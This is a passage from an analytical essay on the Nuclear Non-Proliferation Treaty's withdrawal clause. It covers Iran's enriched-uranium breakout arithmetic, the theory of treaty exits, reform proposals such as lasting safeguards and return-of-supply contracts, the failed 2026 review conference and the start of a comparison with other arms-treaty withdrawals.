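No country has yet developed the means to make nuclear weapons while complying with the treaty, then lawfully withdrawn and built them. North Korea cheated, and Iran, which the IAEA Board has found in non-compliance, has not withdrawn. This use of the loophole is therefore still a prediction, but Iran's uranium makes it possible to quantify.

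### Ninety days' notice and two weeks' work

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, commonly understood as roughly enough for one weapon, according to a passage that Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, quotes from the physicist Ed Lyman. For uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the arithmetic is:

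25 kg ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42 kg of uranium for one significant quantity

400 kg × 0.60 = 240 kg of uranium-235

240 kg ÷ 25 kg = 9.6 significant quantities

An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) gives the same figure of about 42 kilograms for one bomb, if Iran enriched the uranium further to 90 per cent. It puts Iran's stock at 408.6 kilograms on 17 May 2025, up by almost half since the agency's previous report in February. Inspectors use these figures to measure material rather than count bombs, since a government would still have to enrich the uranium and build the weapons.

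Published estimates of breakout time usually cover only the enrichment, that is, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. All of the following date from before the strikes of June 2025:

- The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, estimated that Iran could produce its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at the Fordow plant in less than a week, and enough for seven weapons in three weeks.
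- The US government's estimate in 2024 was "one or two weeks", according to Al Majalla's *Iran has enough material to build 10 nuclear bombs*.
- The Arms Control Association, which Al Majalla also cites, put it at less than two weeks.
- Al Majalla itself mentions two and a half days.

The times are short because most of the enrichment work comes at the start. Nobody outside Iran can now make a comparable estimate with much confidence, because the strikes damaged the plants and the IAEA has lost track of the material.

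The notice period is more than six times as long as even the two-week estimate, but the two periods run one after the other. If Iran had given notice in early 2025 and kept to its obligations until they ended, on the Institute's figures it would have had material for one weapon by about day 97 and for seven by about day 111. Other governments would have had three months to act while inspectors were still in the country, and then about a week before Iran had material for its first weapon. In 2003, the three-month notice period passed without the Security Council agreeing on a statement.

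The stockpile could also keep growing under inspection during the notice period. Liechtenstein (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack*, that the stockpile grew by 32.3 kilograms between 17 May and 13 June 2025. At that pace, it would grow by about 108 kilograms in ninety days, or another two and a half significant quantities.

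A government in a hurry might enrich uranium to weapons grade before withdrawing, since the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. The IAEA called Iran's 60 per cent material a matter of "serious concern", and no other non-nuclear-weapon state was making any, but the level alone did not break the treaty. A member that enriched to 90 per cent under inspection would have to name a peaceful use for the material, and other governments would probably treat it as preparing a bomb. If they did nothing, the member would have finished the enrichment by the time it left the treaty.

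Three months' notice is ample warning when a member has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, because building one and producing fissile material would take far longer. The loophole exists because the treaty lets members both hold these plants and material and leave quickly. Critics who want to close it could try to restrict either permission.

### Why governments want a way out

One argument for keeping Article X is that states may be more willing to join a treaty they can leave. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, argues that uncertainty about the future can make states forgo an agreement that would benefit all of them. States cannot know whether a treaty will still suit them in twenty years, so they protect themselves with provisions for renegotiating, escaping or withdrawing.

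The law professor Laurence Helfer develops the idea of insurance in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). He argues that, other things being equal, an exit clause brings in more members and lets them accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would. But a state may then leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and members who fear this have less reason to invest in complying themselves. Cooperation breaks down if leaving is too easy, but if it is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may stay and cheat.

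States that expect to become more powerful have reason to want an easy exit, since they may later regret terms they accepted while they were weaker. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that such a state will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out before it joins. This fits West Germany, a rising economic power in the 1960s and one of the allies for whom the clause was a concession. No one can know which states would have stayed out of the treaty without Article X, but the governments that wanted the clause were among those whose membership mattered most.

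The theory gives less support to the clause's actual terms. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties. According to Helfer, 60 per cent of them had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods tend to be longer where members face an enforcement problem, meaning each has a strong incentive to cheat while the others comply. The NPT has a severe enforcement problem, but its notice period is three months. Helfer reports that the most common periods are six and twelve months.

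Long notice periods do not necessarily deter states from joining a treaty, at least in other fields. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and states' decisions to sign them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. This is probably because long notice protects members against sudden departures by others. Arms treaties may differ, because a government that fears invasion, unlike one worried about fish stocks, has an urgent reason to want a quick exit.

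Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer withdrawal clauses like those they have signed before, and they suggest that officials and legal advisers come to like familiar wording even when better wording exists. Something similar may have happened with the NPT, whose drafters copied the three-month notice period from the Partial Test Ban Treaty. That treaty did not involve inspectors or stockpiles of safeguarded uranium, so the case for having a withdrawal clause is much stronger than the case for setting the notice period at three months.

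### How often states leave treaties

Withdrawing from treaties is more common than most lawyers had assumed. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Since 1975 a state had left some treaty about once every ten days. But members had left only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, so a few treaties must have lost several members each.

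That is roughly one exit for every 21 ratifications. The NPT has had one announced exit among 191 parties in more than half a century, so by this crude measure its members leave unusually rarely. But many of the exits Helfer counted were administrative, such as replacing an old labour convention with a revised one. His figures also leave out threats to withdraw and notices that states retracted before they took effect, so they would not include anything Iran has done so far.

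Almost no state has used the clause, as its defenders can fairly point out. That doesn't make it safe, because one exit from an arms treaty can matter more than a hundred from labour conventions. It is also unclear from the record how many members stayed because they were content and how many stayed because they had an American guarantee, lacked the technology or feared an attack. If those conditions change, the past rate of exit will be a poor guide to future exits.

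### Open departure and secret cheating

Most cheating on treaties is secret, and Helfer asks why a government would ever announce its withdrawal if it could break the rules instead and probably escape detection. Part of his answer is that withdrawing lawfully avoids the penalties for a breach and does less damage to the government's reputation. He also sees a "somewhat backhanded" kind of respect for law in a state that follows the procedure and explains its decision.

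The practical benefit of the NPT's withdrawal clause is that a member's notice warns every government and the Security Council that something is wrong while inspectors still have a right to be in the country. If a member cannot leave, or expects severe consequences for leaving, it has more reason to build a nuclear plant in secret.

A weakness of this argument is that the clause doesn't oblige any state to act openly. North Korea cheated in secret before it announced its withdrawal, so its notice warned other governments of something they already suspected. A state that expects to be attacked once it announces its departure will also prefer secrecy, as the Iranian politician Bakhshayesh Ardestani's advice implies. The notice works best as a warning when the departing state has complied until then and trusts other governments to negotiate before attacking.

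A treaty with no exit might hold its members better, and some evidence for this comes from North Korea itself. In 1997 it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Helfer recounts that the UN Secretary-General said it could leave only if every other party consented, and Denmark, for one, refused. North Korea apparently accepted this. In 2000 it submitted a long-overdue report to the treaty's committee, and the next year it took part in the committee's review.

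So the lack of an exit clause can keep even a very reluctant state in a treaty. But filing a report is a small burden for a government compared with giving up a nuclear weapon. When more was at stake, states have left organisations that had no exit clause, as Indonesia did with the United Nations in 1965 and the Soviet Union and its allies did with the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They later came back, and all sides pretended they had only paused their participation. Without Article X, North Korea could also have stopped participating and later returned, but it would have acquired a bomb in the meantime.

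### Is the weakness in the wording or in the enforcement?

Many defenders of the clause accept that the treaty failed in North Korea's case but blame the governments that did not respond. In *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Withdrawal Clause*, the French scholar Boutherin wants to preserve the right to leave, provided there are better ways to clarify a state's reasons and the Security Council is able to act when a withdrawal may involve a violation.

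The NPT contains no penalties, and Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, thinks this was deliberate. Only 8 of the 47 security agreements in her sample formally provided for punishment. Her theory predicts that a treaty with an enforcement problem as severe as the NPT's should do so. When such a treaty doesn't, she argues, its members probably chose to handle punishment informally, which gives them flexibility and accommodates members with very different interests. On this view, Article X was never meant to restrain anyone by itself, because everyone understood that powerful states would deal with offenders.

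Such an understanding depends on those states agreeing. Ford blames China for shielding North Korea in the Council from 2003 until the North's first nuclear test. He also argues that Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Ford ran American non-proliferation policy under President Trump, and his account leaves out American choices, such as Washington's failure to press the Council for action in 2003. Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, describes the United States as selective too. He writes that adversaries of Washington or Israel that seek nuclear weapons face sanctions, sabotage and bombs, while America's friends do not know how it would treat them if they did the same.

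The wording of Article X was the same when North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and in 2003, but the outcomes were very different. This is good evidence that politics mattered more than the text.

The wording still matters because it affects how hard the treaty is to enforce. Governments have three months to act before a withdrawal takes effect, and no inspectors afterwards. A longer notice period, or safeguards that survived withdrawal, would give a divided Security Council more time and better information. The wording matters most when the withdrawing state hasn't violated the treaty, because the Council would then have to treat the use of a treaty right as a threat to the peace. It has the power to do so, but a member that wanted to vote no could cite the right to withdraw as its reason.

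### South Korea, a member with a plausible reason

South Korea is a more awkward case because it is an American ally, while most discussions of withdrawal are about hostile governments. It borders North Korea, the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Ford noted that by 2022 several prominent South Korean politicians had called on their country to consider its own nuclear weapons in response to the North's.

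The debate is partly about North Korea and partly about the United States. Perkovich includes South Korea, Japan, Poland, Germany and Turkey among the friends of the United States that may seek nuclear weapons. He thinks these countries worry less about an American attack than about whether the United States would defend them against another country. They must also wonder whether it would lead a sanctions campaign against them if they moved towards leaving the NPT, and whether it would help South Korea if China cut off the country's access to rare earths or the Chinese market. Mukhatzhanova also thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American guarantees add to the pressure to acquire nuclear weapons, which the war with Iran has increased.

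If South Korea gave notice of withdrawal under Article X, it could cite North Korea's nuclear arsenal, which plainly relates to the treaty's subject matter and threatens South Korea's supreme interests. The arsenal would be harder to fit under "extraordinary events", because North Korea tested its first device in 2006 and South Korea has lived with the danger ever since. The end of the American alliance would be a much better event to cite. In the 1960s, Dean Rusk gave the dissolution of NATO as an example of an extraordinary event, and the same reasoning applies to an alliance in Asia.

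Ford accepts that such a withdrawal could be justified. He does not think anyone could in good conscience tell South Korea, Japan, Poland, Estonia or Taiwan to sacrifice its existence for non-proliferation if American guarantees had collapsed and it faced an overwhelming threat of invasion by Russia or China. He also argues that governments ratified a treaty with an exit, so it would be unfair for others to change the terms afterwards. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion as making clear that even using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake, but the Court actually said it could not conclude definitively whether such use would be lawful or unlawful.

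Ford keeps the exception very narrow. He wrote that no country had yet made a serious case that it qualified, and that even a justified exit would increase the risk of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation or escalation. South Korea does not meet his test while the American alliance holds. In 2008 its government also joined the United States in urging all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew from the treaty.

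The ninety-day notice period seems dangerously short to inspectors watching a stockpile like Iran's. But for a threatened country without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea, it is a long time to remain exposed after telling a nuclear-armed neighbour what it intends to do. Because the clause lets each state judge its own reasons for leaving, a longer notice period or automatic penalties would make lawful withdrawal harder both for a future Iran and for the ally Ford has in mind.

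### Leaving as a protest

Pretorius and Sauer (2022) make a more radical argument in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* They argue that members may legitimately leave even if nobody threatens them, and propose withdrawal as a way to push the nuclear-weapon states towards disarmament. They judge legitimacy by three criteria from the political theorist David Beetham: whether an arrangement follows the rules, whether its members' shared beliefs justify it, and whether members show their consent through their actions.

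Withdrawal passes the first test easily, because Article X permits it. On the second, Pretorius and Sauer contend that non-nuclear states accepted an unequal treaty because they expected disarmament, which has not happened. On the third, many of those states have already gone outside the NPT to create the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. Pretorius and Sauer also draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that dissatisfied members of an organisation can either complain or leave. They believe complaining has failed, because the nuclear-weapon states have been "tone-deaf" to it. They concede that departures would weaken the NPT and might destroy it, but they hope something better would replace it.

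The failure of another review conference in 2026 strengthens their point about complaint, but their case under Article X is weaker than it looks. A member would have to cite extraordinary events that jeopardized its supreme interests, and fifty years of slow disarmament is a long-standing grievance rather than an event. But Sweden's delegate suggested in the 1960s that blatant disregard of the disarmament aims might qualify, so a notice of withdrawal in protest would not be absurd. A collapse of the remaining limits on nuclear arsenals would give it a firmer basis.

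Ford rejects this approach and lists withdrawal over the treaty's alleged unfairness among the exits that governments should deter. He argues that non-nuclear states gain a great deal from their neighbours' promises not to build bombs, so they are not just doing the nuclear powers a favour. Conversely, Joyner observes that a member that sees few benefits in staying may find withdrawal attractive. Whether protest makes sense therefore depends on what a country thinks its neighbours would do if the treaty collapsed. South Africa or Ireland might feel safe enough to take the risk, but a country next to a potential nuclear power probably would not.

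The plan also relies on other governments believing the protesters. The states most likely to leave for the sake of disarmament are those least likely to want a bomb, and they would presumably promise to stay non-nuclear under the ban treaty. But once a dozen respectable countries had left because the nuclear powers had broken their promises, a government with 400 kilograms of enriched uranium could give the same reason for leaving.

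## Proposals to raise the cost of withdrawal

Governments that want to make leaving the NPT harder have to do it without changing Article X, because any one of more than thirty governments could block an amendment. Even if an amendment passed, it would not bind the members that worry reformers most, because a government that wanted to keep the current withdrawal terms could decline to ratify it.

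Reformers therefore do not try to remove the right to withdraw. In *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a working paper submitted to the NPT Review Conference, thirty-nine governments, including the United States, Russia and China, called withdrawal a "sovereign right" and denied any wish to amend the treaty. Twelve non-nuclear-weapon states, including Japan, Germany, Mexico and Nigeria, also accepted the right in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), but argued that its use should not "open loopholes" at the expense of the remaining members.

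Whether the proposals would work depends mostly on whose consent they need.

### Automatic review by the Security Council

Article X requires a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council but does not oblige the Council to act. After the Council took no action in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA suggested that a notice should prompt an "automatic review". A panel of former leaders and ministers, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, wanted it to prompt an immediate check of the state's compliance, ordered by the Council if necessary.

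George Bunn and John Rhinelander, who described both ideas in a 2005 article for the Arms Control Association, wanted the Council to commit publicly, before the next case arose, to examining whether any state that withdrew was doing so to make nuclear weapons. If so, the Council would decide whether this threatened the peace and how to prevent it. There were two precedents for acting before a particular crisis. In 1992 the leaders of the Council's members had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and in 2004 the Council had adopted Resolution 1540, a general measure to keep such weapons from terrorists.

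Reviewing a withdrawal requires the full three months of notice. The first recommendation in the 2015 NPT Review Conference paper is that a withdrawing state send a formal diplomatic note to every party and to the Council, with reasons "as detailed and specific as possible". The three months would run from the date of that note, and no earlier declaration or letter of intention could shorten them. This is plainly a response to North Korea's one-day notice. Russia and China both signed the paper. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative goes further and treats a notice as invalid if it skips any of Article X's requirements. Asada and other lawyers would disagree, because they regard the requirements as duties and think a state that breaches them has still withdrawn.

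The Council adopted a mild version of these ideas in Resolution 1887 of 24 September 2009. It undertook to address any withdrawal without delay, though it could meet that commitment just by holding a meeting. It also "encouraged" nuclear suppliers to secure the return of what they had sold to a departing member, and "urged" states to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. Ford calls the resolution the only action anyone has taken on the proposals, and notes that it is not binding.

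Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards when North Korea left the treaty, proposed a much stronger commitment in January 2020. As Ford explains, Goldschmidt accepted that denying members the right to withdraw was "impossible" and looked for ways to dissuade them. He wanted the Council to adopt a "generic" resolution, legally binding and written before anyone knew which state it would apply to. The resolution would:

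- give the IAEA wider inspection rights in any state that had broken its safeguards agreement
- keep all sensitive fuel-cycle plants in a withdrawing state under "irreversible" safeguards
- forbid the state to use previously safeguarded material and facilities to make weapons
- define any announcement of withdrawal as a threat to international peace and security, which would open the way to Chapter VII measures.

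He also offered a narrower version of the last point that would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its safeguards obligations.

The main advantage of this plan is that the Council would adopt the resolution before a crisis. During a crisis, each permanent member knows whether the departing state is a friend and votes accordingly. With the resolution already in place, a permanent member that wanted to release its friend from the safeguards would need a new resolution, which the others could veto. The snapback of sanctions on Iran worked in the same way. Goldschmidt's resolution would also lay the groundwork for further penalties, but the Council would still have to vote on those once the state had left.

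The broad version would treat a South Korea facing invasion the same as a government that had cheated for years. The narrow version would spare South Korea, but it would also spare a member that built a stockpile under inspection and left with a clean record, the loophole that critics of Article X complain about. Ford agrees with Goldschmidt that governments should deter withdrawal in almost every imaginable case, but sees little chance that the Council will adopt a generic resolution, because Russia and China can guess which countries it would affect first.

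### Responsibility for earlier breaches

In 2004 France asked NPT members to affirm the rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention that leaving a treaty does not cancel responsibility for earlier violations. Japan and the United States made the same request in 2005, and the 2015 and 2022 working papers repeat it. Japan told the 2026 review conference that a notice of withdrawal cannot absolve a state of illicitly acquiring nuclear capabilities, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

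Holding a state responsible after withdrawal for breaches it committed as a member is the easiest remedy to support because it restates existing law. It prevents a government from arguing that leaving the treaty cured the breach. But it comes with no penalty and no court. North Korea remains responsible for expelling inspectors while it was still a member, yet it has faced few consequences for doing so, since the Security Council imposed sanctions only after the first nuclear test. The remedy also has no effect on a member that complied until the day it left.

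In 2004 Germany went further and proposed that a state should not be able to use its right to withdraw while it is violating the treaty. In their Arms Control Association article, Bunn and Rhinelander urged the 2005 conference to recommend this rule to the Security Council. The rule would have kept North Korea's safeguards agreement legally in force. But Article X contains no such condition, so the proposal comes close to an amendment. Someone would also have to decide whether the state was violating the treaty. Neither the 2015 paper nor the Initiative's paper includes the proposal.

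### Safeguards that outlive membership

The most valuable remedy would be to keep inspectors in the withdrawing country after the treaty ceases to apply. In 2005 the European Union's twenty-five members agreed on a "common approach", quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev. Under it, all nuclear materials, equipment, technologies and facilities that a state had developed for peaceful purposes would remain restricted to peaceful uses after it withdrew, and therefore under safeguards. The 2015 paper adopts almost the same principle.

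Bunn and Timerbaev defend it as fair. By joining the NPT, a state tells the world that its nuclear plants are for peaceful use, and other countries let it acquire them on that understanding, so it should not be free to leave and use them for a weapons programme. Another argument is that the NPT allows suppliers to export nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. If those safeguards end when the buyer withdraws, the supplier may end up helping to build a bomb.

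These arguments do not give the IAEA legal authority to inspect a state that has left the NPT, because the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement ends with its membership. A binding Security Council resolution could provide that authority, as Goldschmidt proposed. Otherwise the state has to consent, preferably long before it considers leaving. Ford suggests that non-nuclear-weapon states negotiate a fallback with the IAEA now. If a state then withdrew from the NPT, older-style safeguards that do not depend on membership would replace its comprehensive agreement and continue indefinitely.

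A fallback agreement would close most of the gap for any state that signed one. But a government considering withdrawal has every reason to refuse, and nobody can force it to sign. Ford proposes making the agreement a condition of nuclear supply. That gives suppliers leverage over countries that want to import reactors, but little over a country that can already build what it needs.

The 2015 NPT Review Conference paper has the same limitation. Its principle applies to everything a member established for peaceful purposes, whoever built it. But the mechanisms it mentions are supply agreements and contracts, which cover only imported items and whatever the state derives from them.

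A rule on supplied equipment could leave out much of a nuclear program like North Korea's. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that North Korea copied its Yongbyon reactor from a British one whose design was public, and that the fuel probably came largely from its own mines. They found it unclear what such a rule would have required the country to give up.

### Returning equipment, and contracts that require it

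Many governments also want a withdrawing state to return the nuclear items it imported. France proposed this in 2004. Under the European Union's approach, the state would have to stop using the items and freeze them, so that it could later dismantle them or return them under IAEA control. Japan wanted suppliers to arrange in advance for the "return or neutralization" of such items.

The 2015 paper leaves the choice to the supplier, which may ask the departing state to return or dismantle the items. If the supplier does not ask, or cannot take them back for technical reasons, they should stay under safeguards for the rest of their lives. This exception would matter a great deal in practice. A country can ship out fresh fuel, but not a power reactor that has run for twenty years. No one can return the training of its engineers either, although Germany's proposal covered "know-how" and would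 have restricted it to peaceful use for ever. (Similar questions arise about chips and trained models under a treaty limiting AI.)

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wants supply contracts to include the right of return from the start. The supplier could reclaim equipment and material if the buyer withdrew from or terminated its safeguards agreement, or if the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. It could also reclaim any "special nuclear material" the buyer had produced with them, such as plutonium from a reactor's spent fuel. Including non-compliance is sensible because the supplier could act while inspectors were still in the country, instead of waiting for a notice of withdrawal.

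Contracts have a considerable advantage over the other remedies because the buyer has agreed to the terms in exchange for something it wanted, so it cannot easily complain that others rewrote the treaty without its consent. Contracts also don't need a Security Council vote. Goldschmidt wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, to require irreversible safeguards before any nuclear transfer. Ford would treat a buyer's refusal to promise the return of supplied items as a sign that it might want weapons and a good reason not to sell.

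Competition between suppliers weakens these conditions, because buyers can turn to an exporter that asks for less. Ford complained in 2022 that only the United States and Japan insisted on an Additional Protocol as a condition of supply, while China, France, Russia and South Korea did not. The supplier must also be willing to use its rights. Russia, for instance, would have to choose between enforcing a contract against Iran and keeping its business at Bushehr. Even if a supplier tries to enforce its contract, the withdrawing state could deny access and keep the fuel, leaving the supplier with a legal claim and perhaps a reason for sanctions.

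The 2015 paper's last recommendation is that members consider ending all further supply to a state that withdraws. This needs no cooperation from the departing state, but it would hurt a country that depends on imported reactor fuel much more than one that doesn't.

### Acting without the Council

Ford concludes that governments that care about non-proliferation should stop waiting for the Security Council. They could announce together, before any crisis, that they will act against a withdrawal that threatens international peace. They could also pass national laws that automatically impose sanctions when a state withdraws after violating the treaty. A finding of a violation by the IAEA, the Council or the sanctioning country's own authorities would trigger the sanctions. American allies could also agree that a withdrawal by a violator or a hostile country threatens their collective security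 and might justify a request for help under NATO's mutual defence clause, Article 5.

Automatic sanctions would be more credible than promises, because a government would have to change its own law to avoid imposing them. But only the Security Council can oblige every state to act, and this plan bypasses it. A state that trades mainly with China could bear American and European sanctions more easily than sanctions under a Chapter VII resolution. National findings would also invite the charge that governments punish their enemies and excuse their friends. Talk of Article 5 might encourage a country to build a bomb in secret before withdrawing.

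### The case against new conditions

Opponents point out that governments ratified a treaty that allows withdrawal, as Ford concedes. They argue that if a conference or the Security Council now decides that a departing state must keep accepting inspectors, return its equipment and face sanctions, the right to withdraw will have little practical value. In their view, these conditions would have the effect of amendments even if they were called "consequences."

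The conditions would also fall almost entirely on the non-nuclear members. The nuclear-weapon states already have their weapons, so keeping their civilian plants under safeguards would deny them nothing, and each of them can veto Council action against itself. The possibility of leaving is one of the few ways the other members can press for disarmament, and the proposals would remove much of that pressure.

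Ford attributes views of this kind to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and thinks they are sincere but mistaken. Sponsors have often tried to reassure the movement by limiting their measures to states that had violated the treaty, but Ford says this has not persuaded it. Even these limited measures give governments a reason for distrust, because somebody has to decide who is a violator. According to the United Nations transcript, Iran dismissed the Board's finding against it at the 2026 conference as the product of a "narrow, deeply divisive vote". Governments that fear a similar vote will not want it to trigger severe penalties automatically.

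The working papers show a less united opposition than Ford describes. No African, Latin American or Arab government sponsored the 2015 paper. But Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, sponsored the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative paper in 2022. Turkey also sponsored it, although Ford lists Turkey among the countries with an interest in keeping withdrawal easy.

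Russia and China are also hard to classify. In a 2005 report that Bunn and Timerbaev quote, Russia called withdrawal a matter of "exceptional sensitivity" and supported "political measures and procedures" to make states more responsible in deciding to leave, as long as these did not revise the treaty. Russia and Ukraine submitted a paper on withdrawal in 2010, and the 2015 text built on that paper. China joined in 2015.

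Ford argues that Russia and China do not want withdrawal to become too difficult for countries such as Iran and North Korea. Their support for the 2015 paper is consistent with his argument, because the paper would have required little of them. Most of its recommendations say what parties "should" or "could" do, and none would commit a permanent member to a particular vote. Russia and China have instead resisted pressure on a particular state, as in 2003.

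The objection that new conditions rewrite the treaty is strongest against Germany's proposal and against sanctions that follow from withdrawal alone. It is weak against rules on how to write a notice, and against responsibility for past breaches, which already exists in law. Contracts fall between these cases because a buyer is free to refuse the terms. But if every supplier demanded the same terms, a buyer that refused them would have no supplier, and Article IV promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology. At the 2026 conference, Cameroon wanted members to justify any measure limiting peaceful nuclear trade under the treaty and to review it periodically. China called for the removal of "excessive and unreasonable restrictions", and Canada replied that export controls make nuclear trade possible.

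### The 2026 review conference

Review conferences are the obvious place to endorse such proposals, but none has done so. The 2005 conference agreed on nothing of substance. In 2010 members adopted a final document but reached no conclusion on withdrawal. All five nuclear-weapon states supported the 2015 paper, but that year's conference failed over an unrelated issue when the United States blocked the final document because of plans for a meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies (Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Members must adopt the whole document by consensus, so a dispute over one paragraph is enough to block the rest.

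In 2026 the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft with two paragraphs on withdrawal, numbered 81 and 82. They affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for its earlier violations. When a committee discussed the paragraphs, Canada, Japan and Cameroon supported them. No one at that meeting objected, including China and Iran, which both spoke on other matters.

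The paragraphs then seem to have been cut. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the third revision, of 21 May, reduced the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. The United Nations account of the final draft, Rev.4, describes a short document organised under disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process. Neither that account nor *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) mentions any language on withdrawal. A sentence may have survived under non-proliferation, but it would have no standing because the conference never adopted the draft.

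A dispute over Iran ended the conference on 22 May. A paragraph still in brackets called for states to comply with their safeguards agreements and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the conference president had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. Viet did not put the text to a decision, so neither government had to block it openly.

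The word "never" goes further than the NPT, which binds a state only while it is a member. Accepting the word would have made it politically harder for Iran to explain a later notice under Article X, although a conference document could not have removed Iran's right to withdraw.

Russia's objections apparently led to the removal of a paragraph on North Korea as well. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* states that other members do not recognise North Korea's exit as legally valid. No review conference has taken so firm a position, and in 2026 the members could not agree even to mention the country's weapons.

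The United Kingdom also argued that the treaty gives no standalone right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because Article IV protects the use of nuclear energy only if it conforms with the treaty's promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. If members accepted this reading, they could narrow the loophole by refusing to share enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a withdrawing state would leave with less nuclear technology. Iran replied that its right to peaceful nuclear activity was unconditional.

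The United States tried to save the draft's provisions on improving future reviews by making them a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next review conference will meet in 2031.

### Ninety days under today's rules

Suppose a member without nuclear weapons and with a clean inspection record sends a proper notice of withdrawal. It has an imported power reactor, an enrichment plant it built itself, and a stock of enriched uranium from its own mines. One permanent member of the Security Council is its close partner.

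| Time | What could happen | Does it depend on an unvetoed vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The three months begin. The ban on nuclear weapons and the safeguards agreement still apply. | No |
| First days | The Council meets, as it promised in Resolution 1887. | No, because the veto does not cover procedural decisions |
| First weeks | The IAEA's Board meets, and inspectors use their existing rights to measure the declared stock. | No, because no Board member has a veto |
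| Any time | Other governments negotiate, stop nuclear supplies or impose their own sanctions. | No |
| Before day 90 | The Council orders the state to postpone its exit, stop enriching or keep its inspectors. | Yes |
| Day 90 | The exit takes effect and comprehensive safeguards end. Older safeguards may continue on the imported reactor. | No, if such an agreement exists |
| After day 90 | The supplier demands its fuel and equipment back. | No, if the contract provides for it |
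| After day 90 | Inspectors remain at the enrichment plant and keep track of its uranium. | Yes, unless the state has agreed to it |

The first weeks would probably go better than in 2003. The Council has promised to take up the matter, and the 2015 paper recommends that the IAEA's Board seek a final inventory of everything under safeguards. If the inventory was accurate, other governments could use it to judge how much material the state would have on day 91 and how close it was to a weapon. But no conference has endorsed that recommendation, and the state could limit inspectors to the access its safeguards agreement already required and still leave on time.

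If the state obstructed them, it would lose its clean record. The Board could report it to the Council, and countries with laws like those Ford proposes could impose sanctions at once. The state's partner could still veto a binding resolution.

From day 90 the imported reactor would be the best-protected part of the programme, although the enrichment plant is more dangerous. Supply contracts would not cover the plant or its uranium, because the state made both itself. Goldschmidt's resolution would cover them without a new vote, but the Council would have to adopt it before the state gave notice, and the state's partner could veto it then too.

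## Withdrawals from other arms treaties under similar clauses

North Korea was weak and isolated when it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and it had already broken its safeguards agreement. Evidence of how exit clauses work for other kinds of government has to come from other arms treaties. The United States has used the supreme-interests formula to leave two of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Five European democracies gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Russia and Ukraine have suspended treaties without leaving them.

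### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against long-range missiles. The theory was that neither side would strike first without protection against retaliation. Article XV allowed withdrawal on six months' notice under the supreme-interests formula.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, went to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In it, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that American relations with Russia were now cooperative. It also said that various states and "non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use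 them against the United States, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles.

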